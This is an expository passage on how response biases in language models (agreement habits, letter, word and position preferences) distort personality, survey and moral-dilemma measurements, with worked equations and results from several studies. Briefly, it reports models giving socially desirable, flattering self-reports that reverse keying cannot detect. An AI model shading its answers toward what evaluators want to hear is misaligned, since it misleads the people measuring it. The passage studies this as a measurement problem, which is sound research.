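Here x is a model's answer to an item, m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5), θ is the model's level of the trait, b is its response bias, and ε is noise specific to the item. The keying, k, is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias b is positive if the model leans towards the high end of the scale and negative if it leans towards the low end. A strong trait raises the answers to forward-keyed items and lowers the answers to reverse-keyed ones, while bias moves both in the same direction.

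Over many items the noise roughly cancels. The average answer to the forward-keyed items is then F = θ + b, and the average to the reverse-keyed items, before any flipping, is R = 2m − θ + b. Subtracting one from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed extraversion items and 3.6 on the reverse-keyed ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half the difference is 0.3, so its trait estimate is 3.3, slightly above the midpoint of 3. Half the sum is 3.9, so its bias is 0.9. The forward-keyed items alone would have given a score of 4.2, suggesting an outgoing model, while the reverse-keyed items alone would have suggested a reserved one, since 3.6 flips to 2.4.

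The gap between those two scores, 1.8, is twice the bias b. Sühr's agree bias measures the same gap on a five-point scale, so the values of 0.6 and 1.5 correspond to a b of 0.3 and 0.75.

Most questionnaires fall between these extremes. If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the equation gives a total score of θ + (1 − 2p)b. The model in the example would score 3.84 with 20 per cent of the items reversed and 3.3 with half reversed.

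The two contrasts are easy to confuse. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) report that they did so in an earlier audit of models as simulated survey respondents. The audit measured acquiescence as the forward average minus the reverse average, which is the contrast for the trait and gives zero for a respondent who agrees with everything. The human answers to reverse-keyed items had also already been flipped, while the model answers had not. On "I usually resist new ideas", GPT-5.4 mini's average of 1.97 therefore seemed far from the human average of 4.14, but the human average before flipping was 1.86. The audit had put the model's shift towards agreement at +1.29. With the half-sum formula and matching data, it was +0.21 human standard deviations.

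### Differences between 56 models

The same equation gives a test of whether models differ mainly in trait or in bias. The forward and reverse averages would correlate at −1 across models that differed only in trait, since a higher forward average would mean a lower reverse average, and at +1 across models that differed only in bias, since both averages would rise and fall together. In general, the covariance of the two averages is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait, so it is positive when bias varies more and negative when trait varies more. If trait and bias are independent and there are enough items for the noise to be negligible, the share of the variance that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between the two averages.

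Meyer and colleagues applied this to the 300-item inventory, which is nearly balanced on all five traits. They tested 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and ten proprietary ones, presenting each item in a new conversation. The comparison group was 20,993 people who had taken the same inventory. The table gives the correlation between forward and reverse averages, with a separate column excluding the five models that gave the same number every time.

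| Trait | All 56 models | The 51 models whose answers varied | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

By this measure, bias accounts for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models and 9 to 16 per cent of the variation between people. Without the five constant responders, bias still accounts for about 78 to 87 per cent of the variation between models. The lowest confidence limit in that smaller panel is a correlation of +0.32, for agreeableness, which implies a share of 66 per cent.

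A shared bias of this size would also make scores on unrelated traits correlate. Suppose two traits are independent, each is measured only with forward-keyed items, and each model's bias is the same on both scales. The equation implies that the two scores would correlate at about the bias share, which is 0.81 to 0.90 for models like these and 0.09 to 0.16 for people. The models' scores would then fall far short of Campbell and Fiske's requirement that measures of different traits not correlate too strongly.

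These shares describe differences between respondents and don't depend on the average level of the trait. If the trait varies across models with a standard deviation of 0.2 and the bias with one of 0.5, the bias share is 86 per cent. If the trait's standard deviation were 0.6, the same amount of bias would account for only 41 per cent. Developers train most assistants towards similar behaviour, so some of the high share may reflect how alike the models are. The comparison with humans is also a little unfair, because psychologists choose the items of a personality inventory partly for how well forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items oppose each other in people.

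However, Meyer and colleagues' trait estimates for individual models cluster near the midpoint on all five traits, while the bias estimates are spread widely on both sides of zero. The typical model in this panel therefore did not have a strong trait profile once bias was separated out.

A model can instead play many characters, which creates more variation in the trait. Sühr and colleagues collected 100 completed questionnaires from each model, using a different short persona in each prompt, such as a person who loves to hike. In human data, forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items for the same trait have opposite signs in a factor analysis. Even with personas, only GPT-4 among the three 2023 models tested showed this pattern, and only to a limited extent.

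### Model size and the ten proprietary models

Among the 46 open models, larger ones tended to be slightly less biased, but the correlations between the absolute size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count ranged only from −0.14 to −0.25 across the five traits, and none was statistically significant. Proprietary models had less bias than open ones on every trait, and the difference was statistically significant for agreeableness (p = 0.007) and neuroticism (p = 0.028). The proprietary models' median bias matched that of individual people on agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about twice as large on openness and extraversion, and was in between on neuroticism.

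Meyer and colleagues consider this comparison too generous to the models, because random noise in one person's answers inflates the estimate of that person's bias. They also compared the models with the average of all the human respondents, and every group of models was more biased than that average. But averaging also removes real bias, since people who tend to agree cancel out people who tend to disagree. This makes the average a very strict standard for an individual model, so the fairest comparison probably lies between the two.

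The evidence on proprietary models is thin because it comes from only ten, all tested in April and May 2026: three versions of Claude, three of GPT-5.4, two of Qwen, one of Gemini and one of Grok. Their forward and reverse averages also correlated positively, but less strongly than those of the open models, and Meyer and colleagues treat this result as descriptive. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.3 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.41 to 0.78, so the answers could reflect mostly trait or mostly bias. Half of the full panel had 7.5 billion parameters or fewer, so the headline shares mainly describe small open models rather than the models most people use.

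### Internal consistency and the choice of items

Meyer and colleagues then added 24 scales and tasks from a battery that psychologists use to measure willingness to take risks. With the five personality scales, this made 29 instruments, some with no reverse-keyed items and some with half their items reverse-keyed. They measured consistency as the average correlation between items after flipping the reverse-keyed answers. The models' answers tended to appear less consistent on instruments with a larger share of reverse-keyed items. The correlation between that share and consistency was −0.95 for the models and −0.41 for people.

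Reversing some items reduces how much bias can add to a test's apparent consistency. On a long test, the average covariance between items is close to σ²θ + (1 − 2p)²σ²b, where p is the share of reversed items and σ²θ and σ²b are the variances of trait and bias. With no reversed items, all the bias variance counts as consistency. With 20 per cent reversed, 36 per cent of it does, and with half reversed almost none does, so any remaining consistency should come from the trait.

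The average correlation between items in the models' answers was 0.61 on instruments with few or no reversed items and close to zero on balanced ones. Alpha was negative on some balanced instruments, falling to −0.52 on one task, which happens when items that should measure the same trait correlate negatively after the reversed items' scores are flipped. People were less consistent than models on the one-sided instruments but much more consistent on the balanced ones.

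Many of the 29 instruments are parts of the same questionnaire, so they are not independent, and the confidence interval around the correlation of −0.95 (−0.98 to −0.90) is probably too narrow. But the pattern held when the procedure changed. Meyer and colleagues tried ten conditions, varying whether the model could see earlier items, whether they read its answer from the text or from the probabilities it gave each option, and whether the scale ran forwards or backwards. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95, and in each condition it was nearly the same for models above and below 7.5 billion parameters. They ran these extra conditions only on the open models.

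The choice of items also changed the profile of an individual model, as in the worked example. Meyer and colleagues scored 14 instruments twice, once using only the forward-keyed items and once using only the reverse-keyed ones. Their index of average absolute bias was 0.09 for the average person, 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open models, with individual models ranging from 0.15 to 0.99. Even leading models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 had noticeably different profiles depending on which items were scored. A researcher could therefore make many of these models look bold or cautious just by selecting items, even accidentally when choosing a short version of a test.

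### Choices between gambles

Behavioural tasks can also have this problem, even though the model makes choices instead of describing itself. A tendency to choose one label can look like a willingness to take risks.

Meyer and colleagues found that the behavioural tasks followed the same pattern as the questionnaires and were, if anything, more sensitive to bias. Across the instruments that could be compared, the average bias index was 0.51 for risk and 0.30 for personality. One task could overstate its bias because the position of the risky option coincides with whether the gamble involves gains or losses. A model that avoided risk with gains and accepted it with losses, as many people do, could appear to favour a label when it was responding to the content.

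The finding applies to choices between options described in writing. It doesn't show that a model's behaviour is equally unstable when it writes code, advises a user or works through a longer task.

### Flattering answers count as trait

Balanced keying removes acquiescence from the trait score but not social desirability bias. A model that gives socially desirable answers changes its answer when an item is reversed, so the equation counts this bias as part of the trait. If the bias shifts each average in the worked example by half a point, the forward average rises from 4.2 to 4.7 and the reverse average falls from 3.6 to 3.1. The trait estimate then rises from 3.3 to 3.8, while the acquiescence estimate stays at 0.9.

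Meyer and colleagues acknowledge this and say that desirability would appear as variation in the trait. That is true only if models differ in how far their answers shift toward the desirable end. If all 56 models shifted by the same half point, every trait estimate would rise equally, and the spread between models, the correlations and the bias shares would stay the same. The figure of 81 to 90 per cent is therefore compatible with no shift at all or a large one. If the shift does differ between models, as the batch-size experiment by Salecha and colleagues suggests, those differences are part of the remaining 10 to 19 per cent, so not all of that remainder can be credited to real traits.

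The main results for Meyer's panel come from items that the models saw one at a time, which may partly explain why the trait estimates were near the midpoint. In Salecha's experiment, GPT-4 also gave its least flattering answers, with scores near the midpoint, when it saw one item at a time. When the models in Meyer's panel could see earlier items, their consistency still depended on keying, but that result doesn't show whether their average trait estimates moved towards the socially desirable end.

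Meyer and colleagues also argue that the bias doesn't look like a product of post-training. Training a model to please its users should make it more agreeable, yet some of their models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) similarly found that some current models strongly favour "yes" and others strongly favour "no". But different training could push models in different directions, and Meyer and colleagues tested no models from before post-training, so the cause is still unknown. They did find that each model's bias was fairly stable in size and direction, especially within one questionnaire or one type of instrument, so it isn't just noise.

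### When agreeing with both statements isn't a habit

The bias term in the equation includes everything that moves forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers in the same direction, so misreading can be counted as bias. Suppose a model has a true trait level of 4 and no bias, but overlooks the "not" in half of the reverse-keyed items. It answers 4 to the forward-keyed items, 2 to the reversed items it reads correctly and 4 to the ones it misreads. Its reverse average is then 3, which gives a trait estimate of 3.5 instead of 4 and a bias estimate of 0.5 instead of 0.

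Meyer and colleagues checked whether negation explained the result by recalculating the correlations on the personality inventory using only reverse-keyed items without negation, such as "I keep my cool". The correlations changed by between −0.03 and +0.08, so negation explains very little of the result. One of the impulsivity questionnaires, which has a negation in only one of its 30 items, also followed the same pattern as the rest.

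A second possibility, which is harder to exclude, is that a model could truthfully reject both "I like to go to parties" and a statement about preferring to stay at home, because it does neither. The equation would count these two accurate answers as a bias towards disagreement. Similarly, a model that interprets both statements as questions about whether it can write in a certain style might reasonably accept both. Meyer and colleagues note that many items assume a body or a will, and so may not suit models. Accurate rejection of both statements would not explain the five models that gave the same number to all 300 items, but it could account for part of the bias in more capable ones.

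Sühr and several colleagues later took the stronger view that human tests are the wrong instruments for models. Their position paper, *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), compares giving models these tests to attaching a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may return a number even though the robot has no pulse.

Writing good opposites for every item is laborious. Meyer and colleagues suggest an easier alternative that nobody has yet tested on models: reversing the response scale for half the items, so that 5 sometimes means "agree" and sometimes "disagree". This would separate the trait from a preference for high numbers or for a position in the list. Reversing the scale for every item wouldn't do this, because the same end of the scale would still indicate the trait on every item. Even reversing half would not detect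 acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of content, because a model that always agrees would choose whichever number meant "agree", and the tester would count that as the trait. Detecting acquiescence requires reversing the content of items as well.

### What survives when the wording is reversed

Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal of Meyer and colleagues. The closest thing to a reply comes from researchers who accept that human questionnaires work badly on models and build scales from models' answers instead. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) cites the criticism and offers a 48-item inventory with two scales. One covers experiences that developers tend to train models to deny, such as distress and loss of control, and the other covers ones they tend to encourage, such as warmth and a sense of meaning. Across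 41 models and three versions of the inventory, alpha ranged from 0.82 to 0.94. Scores on the original wording correlated at 0.93 with scores from eight months earlier.

These numbers would satisfy most psychologists, but each scale has only four reverse-keyed items out of 24. By Meyer's equation, two thirds of a model's bias would remain in its score. A stable habit of agreeing would also produce a high correlation over eight months. Plisiecki and colleagues report that their scores correlate at about 0.6 with a measure of yea-saying, which checks whether a model endorses both statements in pairs of opposites. In a larger test on open models, the two scales correlated with each other at 0.36, and controlling for yea-saying reduced this to 0.03. They caution that the yea-saying measure uses only four items and that a statistical correction doesn't remove the bias from the scores.

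Plisiecki and colleagues asked the same models the same questions in two roles, as themselves and as a simulated person. This comparison is their best evidence that something other than an answering habit affects the scores. Among the quarter of models that reported the least distress about themselves, agreement with the distress items averaged 0.19 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when they answered as themselves and 0.47 when they answered as a simulated person. A fixed tendency to agree or disagree would have produced similar answers in both roles. The researchers interpret the difference as a kind of socially desirable responding that developers have trained into the models, which reverse keying can't detect.

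Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, used many more reversed items. The study started with 240 rating statements about things that models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing requests, and about half were reverse-keyed. Twenty-five models answered each statement 30 times. Contreras kept 100 items in five groups, each with an alpha of at least 0.93. Within each group, forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items differed by at most 0.22.

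Selection explains part of the difference between this result and the finding that consistency disappears under balanced keying. Contreras kept items whose answers correlated and scored each in the direction that the models' own answers indicated, which makes a high alpha much easier to reach than on a questionnaire whose items and keys are fixed in advance. Two of the five groups, boldness and verbosity, also ended up with few reverse-keyed items, and Contreras advises treating them as forward-keyed only. But the other three contain items on which models' answers move in opposite directions, which a general preference for agreeing can't produce. Questions about what a model does may therefore get more consistent answers than questions about parties. However, Contreras found that the scores had little relation to how the models behaved.

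Reversed questions can also show which models have a consistent view. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked 16 models whether a particular action would be wise, and then whether it would be unwise or a mistake. Three Gemma models, phi-4 and a Mistral model said yes to "wise" on 19 to 36 per cent of the questions and yes to the reversed versions on 75 to 90 per cent, so they were cautious either way. Three Qwen models and one GLM model seemed cautious in the original wording but not in any of the three reversed ones, which suggests that they mostly tended to answer "no". Paraphrases that kept the direction of the question would not have revealed this, since nearly all the models looked cautious in all five of them.

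Moral questions provide some evidence that the most capable models can have both a strong answering bias and a stable position. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families and found some bias towards a form of answer in all of them. But when the models rated both courses of action in each dilemma, with the scales and wordings balanced in both directions, each model's position was fairly stable. The typical spread between equivalent versions was 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the positions on different dilemmas covered the whole scale.

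Another approach replaces reverse-keyed items with a very large number of things to rate. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, including how positive, concrete or morally good each word is. They divided the variation in the ratings into four parts: what all the models agree on about a word, how high or low a model rates words in general (the response bias), how a particular model departs from the others on a particular word, and random noise. The third part, which is specific to the content, made up 16.9 per cent of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8 per cent for how positive a word is to 34.0 per cent for its association with gender. In simulated data without word-specific differences between models, it never exceeded 0.033 per cent.

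A model's departures on one quality were also easier to predict from its own departures on the other 13 than from other models' departures, which suggests that each model has its own pattern. Some of this pattern could still be a response style. The bias term covers only a general shift up or down, so a model that uses the ends of the scale more than others would rate positive words too high and negative words too low, and that would count as a difference in content. But extreme responding alone would not easily explain why the size of these differences varies so much between qualities.

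The word ratings show that models' judgments can differ in ways that a preference for high or low numbers does not explain. They don't show that the personality scores measure personality, because an unusual view of the word "party" is not the same as extraversion. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences persist when the words appear in context, and whether they predict anything about how the models behave.

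## Experiments that rearrange the answer options and the wording

Some experiments, unlike those with reverse-keyed items, keep the substance of a question and change how the model can answer it. They vary the order of the options, the letters beside them, or whether "yes" or "no" means agreement. If the answer changes too, that is a response-form effect, and a score based on any single version partly measures the format.

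### Census questions in random order

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. They recorded the probability each model assigned to each option's letter instead of collecting written answers.

How evenly a model spread its probability across the answer options depended mostly on the model and very little on the question. Larger models spread it more evenly. For example, the population divides almost evenly on a question about sex, while most people answer no when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. The models' answers did not reflect this difference and were about equally spread out on both questions.

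The researchers then shuffled the options. If every answer appears under the letter A equally often, a model that responds only to content should choose A with probability 1/k on a question with k options. They called the departure from 1/k the model's A-bias. Every model had a substantial A-bias, and models with a few billion parameters or fewer often chose the same letter almost every time. The bias remained when the option labelled A moved to other places in the list, so the letter itself had an effect, separate from the effect of being listed first.

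Suppose a model chooses A with probability 0.9, whichever answer it labels. It would seem to describe a population that is 90 per cent male when A is "male" and 10 per cent male when A is "female", and the average over the two orders would be 50 per cent. The results across the panel were similar. Once the researchers averaged over the orders, the answers to every question were nearly evenly spread, which means that much of what had looked like a model's description of the population came from its preference for certain letters.

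A model whose answers are evenly spread after the options are shuffled may still have a view. A strong preference for one letter can hide a weak preference for an answer, and averaging over the shuffled orders removes the letter preference without recovering the weaker one. Census questions are also an extreme case, because a model asked whether "this person" has given birth has no person to describe, whereas moral and political questions have content that a model can weigh.

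### Typos as a control

People also react to the form of a question. In written surveys, for example, they favour options near the top of a list. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether models react in the same way. They started from questions in Pew Research's American Trends Panel and made 2,578 pairs, each with an original and a modified version. Five kinds of modification are known to shift people's answers:

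- turning a choice into a question that begins "wouldn't you agree"
- asking about forbidding something instead of not allowing it
- reversing the options
- adding "don't know" to a scale that already has a middle option
- removing the middle option

Three other modifications misspelled or scrambled words in ways that don't affect people's answers.

The misspellings make the experiment much more informative. A model that changes its answers when the options are reversed may prefer a position, but if it changes them just as readily when "science" becomes "sicence", it may simply be unstable, and the reversal result is then weak evidence of a position preference. Tjuatja and colleagues collected 50 answers to each version from nine models, all from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families. No model shifted in the human direction on all five modifications, and every model reacted significantly to some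 of the misspellings. Llama 2 70B, the most human-like, still reacted to misspellings in the question sets for three of the five biases.

Unlike people, who are harder to sway when they hold a confident opinion, the models were also no more likely to change an answer when they were less certain of it. So they were sensitive to a question's form, but this sensitivity had little in common with the response biases that survey researchers know how to correct.

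### A preference for the word "no"

In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) suspected that the ambiguity of a "yes" to "wouldn't you agree?" had added noise to the earlier results. Braun put about 38,000 question variations to each of five models, in English, German and Polish. The questions came from nine classification tasks, such as deciding whether a contract clause is valid. Each question had five phrasings: a neutral choice between two named options, a plain yes/no question, "do you agree", "don't you agree" and "do you disagree".

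In English, replacing named options with a plain yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to the second option by 31 to 203 per cent. Asking "do you agree" had a similar effect. With "do you disagree", where "no" means agreement, four of the five models still gave more "no" answers than they had given second-option answers in the neutral version. Braun concluded that the models tended to answer "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement. In German and Polish, the phrasing also affected the answers, but in no consistent direction.

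The comparison for "do you disagree" has a problem, because "no" to that question means the first option and so should be compared with how often the model chose the first option in the neutral version. The table gives Braun's English counts on that basis, out of 3,394 questions. The last column combines the "agree" and "disagree" versions. A model with a settled view of each clause should say "yes" to one version and "no" to the other, and so say "yes" half the time overall.

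| Model | Chose the first option | "Yes" to "do you agree" | "No" to "do you disagree" | Share of "yes" across both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,915 | 2,279 | 1,390 | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2,704 | 1,416 | 734 | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,985 | 2,557 | 1,605 | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,768 | 1,289 | 269 | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 2,129 | 1,417 | 1,476 | 49% |

On this count, four models leaned towards "yes" and GPT-4o towards neither word. All five chose the first option less often when the question presented it as a claim, whether rejecting the claim meant answering "yes" or "no". That looks more like a tendency to reject claims than a preference for "no". Part of the shift could also come from the neutral version, which always listed the same option first and so may have inflated that option's count. Braun notes as further limits that every text came from the legal domain and that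 each phrasing had only one prompt.

Better evidence for a bias towards "no" comes from questions with known answers, where the tester can make "yes" correct exactly half the time. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) did this with 6,600 questions on arithmetic, reading comprehension and everyday knowledge. All 12 open models it tested showed a moderate bias towards "no". But *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* also used questions with known answers, and it found strong preferences in both directions. It scored each of 29 models by its accuracy on questions whose correct answer was "yes" or on those whose correct answer was "no", whichever was lower. A model that always answers "yes" therefore scores zero, even if its overall accuracy is 50 per cent. Only nine models beat chance on this measure. Accuracy could also differ by up to 64 percentage points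 between two ways of negating the same question, such as "is it incorrect" and "is it not correct".

The direction of the preference therefore varies with the model and the material. A tester can't assume that models in general say "no" too often and subtract a fixed amount.

### Moral dilemmas

Moral questions have no correct answers to count, but the tester can still check for contradictions. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025).

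In a first study with 285 people, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, more than people did. This is omission bias, a preference for harm through inaction over harm through action. But if the question is "do you intervene?", a model may answer "no" because it prefers inaction or because it prefers the word "no". A second version of the question, in which "no" means acting, can separate the two. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates this with a roommate who needs help while you are on an important call. A model that prefers inaction answers "no" when asked whether to leave the call and "yes" when asked whether to stay on it. A model that prefers the word "no" answers "no" to both questions, so its answers contradict each other.

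Cheung and colleagues found both tendencies. In two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, they reworded the dilemmas and then used everyday ones adapted from Reddit. The bias towards inaction persisted, and most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice reversed depending on the wording. According to 404 Media, the difference between "yes" and "no" versions averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 in the four models. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, named GPT-4o as an exception. A comparison of Llama 3.1 before and after chatbot training suggested that the training introduced both biases.

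The bias towards inaction also affected how altruistic the models appeared. In problems that set self-interest against the common good, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25 per cent of the time when it did not. A test containing only problems in which the altruistic option required no action would have made the models look almost perfectly altruistic.

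Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted models' moral judgments. They concluded that earlier claims about how closely these judgments match people's are untenable.

### Verdict, word and position

A model that leans towards "no" could be responding to its meaning as a verdict (rejecting what the question proposes), to the word itself, or to its position as the last option in a prompt that ends "answer yes or no". Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, took Cheung's result as established and tried to separate the three. A later, much larger version of the study, which also produced the stable graded ratings of moral positions described earlier, covers ten frontier models in 23 configurations that differ mainly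 in how much the model reasons before answering. It uses 20 dilemmas, 19 of them word for word from Cheung's materials, and 1,353,104 trials, each in a new conversation. The main analysis leaves out two dilemmas about a vet because some models refused them.

The basic comparison changes one word, asking "do you approve?" of an action and then "do you oppose?" it. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the action when endorsing it takes a "yes", and p₋ the probability when it takes a "no". Then

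z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The stance, z, runs from −1 (always against the action) to +1 (always for it). The pull of the form, b, is positive if it is towards "yes" and negative if it is towards "no". If a model says "yes" to "do you approve?" with probability 0.9 and "no" to "do you oppose?" with probability 0.5, z is 0.9 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.4 and b is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The model is moderately in favour of the action and moderately biased towards "yes". A tester would have found 90 per cent approval using only the first question and an even split using only the second.

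The same b also equals twice the share of "yes" answers across the two questions, minus 1. In the example, the model answers "yes" to 90 per cent of the first questions and 50 per cent of the second, or 70 per cent overall, so b = 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4.

This b still combines the effects of verdict, word and position. To isolate position, Huang also printed the options as "no or yes". Half the difference between the values of b in the two orders is the effect of position, and their average is the combined effect of the word "no" and the verdict it expresses. To separate those two, Huang replaced the words with neutral labels. One prompt asks the model to answer "A" for yes and "B" for no, and another swaps the letters. Two verbs, two assignments of letters and two printed orders give each dilemma eight versions.

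A respondent that always picks the letter A would affirm in four of the eight and reject in the other four, so its preference would count entirely as a label effect. One that always picks the last option would show only a position effect, and one that always affirms would show only a verdict effect. A respondent with a firm moral view would affirm under one verb and reject under the other, so it would show none of these effects.

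### Two models that a flipped question misjudges

The two most instructive cases in Huang's panel are Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off and GPT-5.6-Luna at its lowest reasoning setting. In the table, the first three rows come from questions with the words "yes" and "no", and the position row is the total minus the row above it. The last row comes from the lettered versions.

| Effect | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
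|---|---|---|
| Apparent bias, with "yes" printed first | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Part due to the word and its verdict | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Part due to position | about −0.21 | about −0.05 |
| Pull towards the affirmative verdict, with letters | +0.04 | +0.42 |

An apparent bias of −0.91 means that Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" about 95 per cent of the time, whether the question was about approving or opposing. When the answer options were letters instead of words, the bias towards rejection disappeared, but the model showed a preference of about 0.40 for one of the two letters. Nearly all of its bias therefore depended on surface features of the question (the word, the letter or the place on the page). A tester who checked only by flipping the question might wrongly conclude that the model is disposed to reject moral proposals.

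Luna passes the same check. When it has to answer in words, its answers to "approve" and "oppose" are almost perfect opposites on average, which usually counts as a sign of consistency. But when letters labelled the answer options, it gave the affirmative verdict about 71 per cent of the time, whichever verb the question used. The bias towards the affirmative was similar with numerals (+0.38) and with plus and minus signs (+0.39). Either the word "no" offsets this bias when Luna answers in words, or the bias arises only with other labels. In both cases, flipping the question while keeping word answers does not reveal the bias.

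Both figures have limitations. For Sonnet 4.5, the automatic scoring could use only 736 of 1,728 complete sets of yes/no answers, and the lettered result is based on 11 of the 18 dilemmas. With numerals, where all 18 contributed, the verdict effect was −0.13, still small beside −0.91. Luna's result depends on how the experimenter reverses the question. When Huang reworded the whole question in Cheung's style, asking about one course of action and then about its alternative, Luna's pull towards the affirmative verdict fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, with confidence intervals that included zero. Luna instead showed a pull of −0.29 towards "no". The +0.42 figure therefore describes Luna's answers to one kind of question and may not reflect a general inclination to affirm.

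Sonnet 4.5's double rejection did not persist when letters replaced the words "approve" and "oppose". The two words aren't true opposites, and an undecided person can reasonably say "no" to both, but this is probably not the main explanation. The question means the same thing with letters, so the double rejection should have persisted if it were. Huang also found that Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini were both close to undecided on nearly all the dilemmas, yet the combined effect of word and verdict was large in Sonnet 4.5 and close to zero in GPT-5.4 mini.

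The first version of Huang's study found no verdict effect in any frontier model and a substantial yes/no bias only in Claude models. The later version found verdict effects in Luna, GPT-5.4 mini (+0.22) and Claude Sonnet 5 (+0.26). A check designed for one generation of models could therefore miss the main bias in the next generation.

More reasoning usually helped, but how much varied by model and by type of effect. It brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias 0.70 closer to zero. In Sonnet 4.6, the maximum reasoning setting reduced the position effect from −0.13 to −0.02 but left the word effect in place. Luna's apparent bias hardly changed between its lowest and highest settings, while its hidden verdict effect fell from +0.42 to +0.22. Models also don't always reason when asked to. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning on 96.5 per cent of calls.

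### Clear-cut questions hide the bias

Huang found that the form of the question mattered most on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided. A simple model describes this:

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. θ is the model's position on the dilemma according to its graded ratings, and the format shifts that position by m in either direction. The scale s describes how gradually answers change with position, so a small s means a decisive model.

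Consider a model with m = 0.2 and s = 0.2. When θ is 0, it endorses the action with probability 0.73 in one form and 0.27 in the other, a difference of 0.46. When θ is 0.8, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.95, a difference of only 0.04. The format shifts the model's leaning by the same amount in both dilemmas, but in the second the model is too far from being equally likely to endorse or reject the action for the shift to change the probability much.

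A small average bias can therefore mean that the format has little effect on a model or that the test contained few questions that were hard for it. Gemini 3 Flash had almost no apparent bias, but only three of the dilemmas were near its tipping point, and the fitted curves suggest that the word and the position had opposite effects. Survey researchers see a similar pattern in people, who are easier to sway when unsure. Tjuatja and colleagues saw a different pattern in models three years older.

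Huang tested the equation by predicting Claude Haiku 4.5's biases on ten new dilemmas before scoring its yes/no answers. The predicted word effect was −0.44 and the measured effect was −0.49; for position, the values were −0.37 and −0.32. These predictions were close, but those for individual dilemmas were poor (correlations of 0.20 and 0.39), and for position, reusing the average from the old dilemmas would have been more accurate. The equation explains why biases shrink on easy questions better than it predicts individual answers.

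### Reducing the effect of the format

Asking the same question many times is the least useful remedy. In Huang's graded ratings, 40 per cent of repeated questions got the same answer every time, and in the typical configuration random variation between repeats made up only about 10 per cent of the variation between differently worded versions. A hundred answers to one wording can give a very precise estimate, but a different wording would change it.

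Averaging over opposite versions, as z does, works better. A constant preference for a word, letter or position cancels out, just as acquiescence does on a balanced questionnaire. But averaging can't add information that the answers lack. Because p₊ and p₋ both lie between 0 and 1, the sizes of z and b can't add up to more than 1. With an average b of −0.91, Sonnet 4.5's stance could average at most 0.09 in either direction in that format, which would make it look undecided about everything. On the graded scale, the same model's positions ran from −0.95 to +0.67.

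The graded scale asks how acceptable an action is, for instance from 0 to 10, and so avoids "yes" and "no". Huang's balanced version averages 24 conditions, which cancels a preference for high numbers but takes many more questions than a single rating. It also can't show whether a stable position is sincere or sensible. Gemini 3 Flash rated the sacrificial action in a dilemma about Rwanda at +0.99, while the frontier models averaged −0.67. A check of its written explanations and free choices confirmed that the rating reflected its position. These remedies, like reverse keying, don't detect social desirability bias.

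A third option is to let the model answer in its own words. Huang asked the model what it would do, without offering labels, and had a second model sort each reply into one of two courses of action. Two judges from different model families both found a clear commitment in 97.5 per cent of 23,035 replies, and they never disagreed about which choice such a reply made. Across 21 configurations, the resulting stances had a median correlation of 0.87 with the graded scale and also 0.87 with z. Campbell and Fiske looked for this kind of agreement between different methods, but results for only one trait can't show that the methods would also distinguish between traits.

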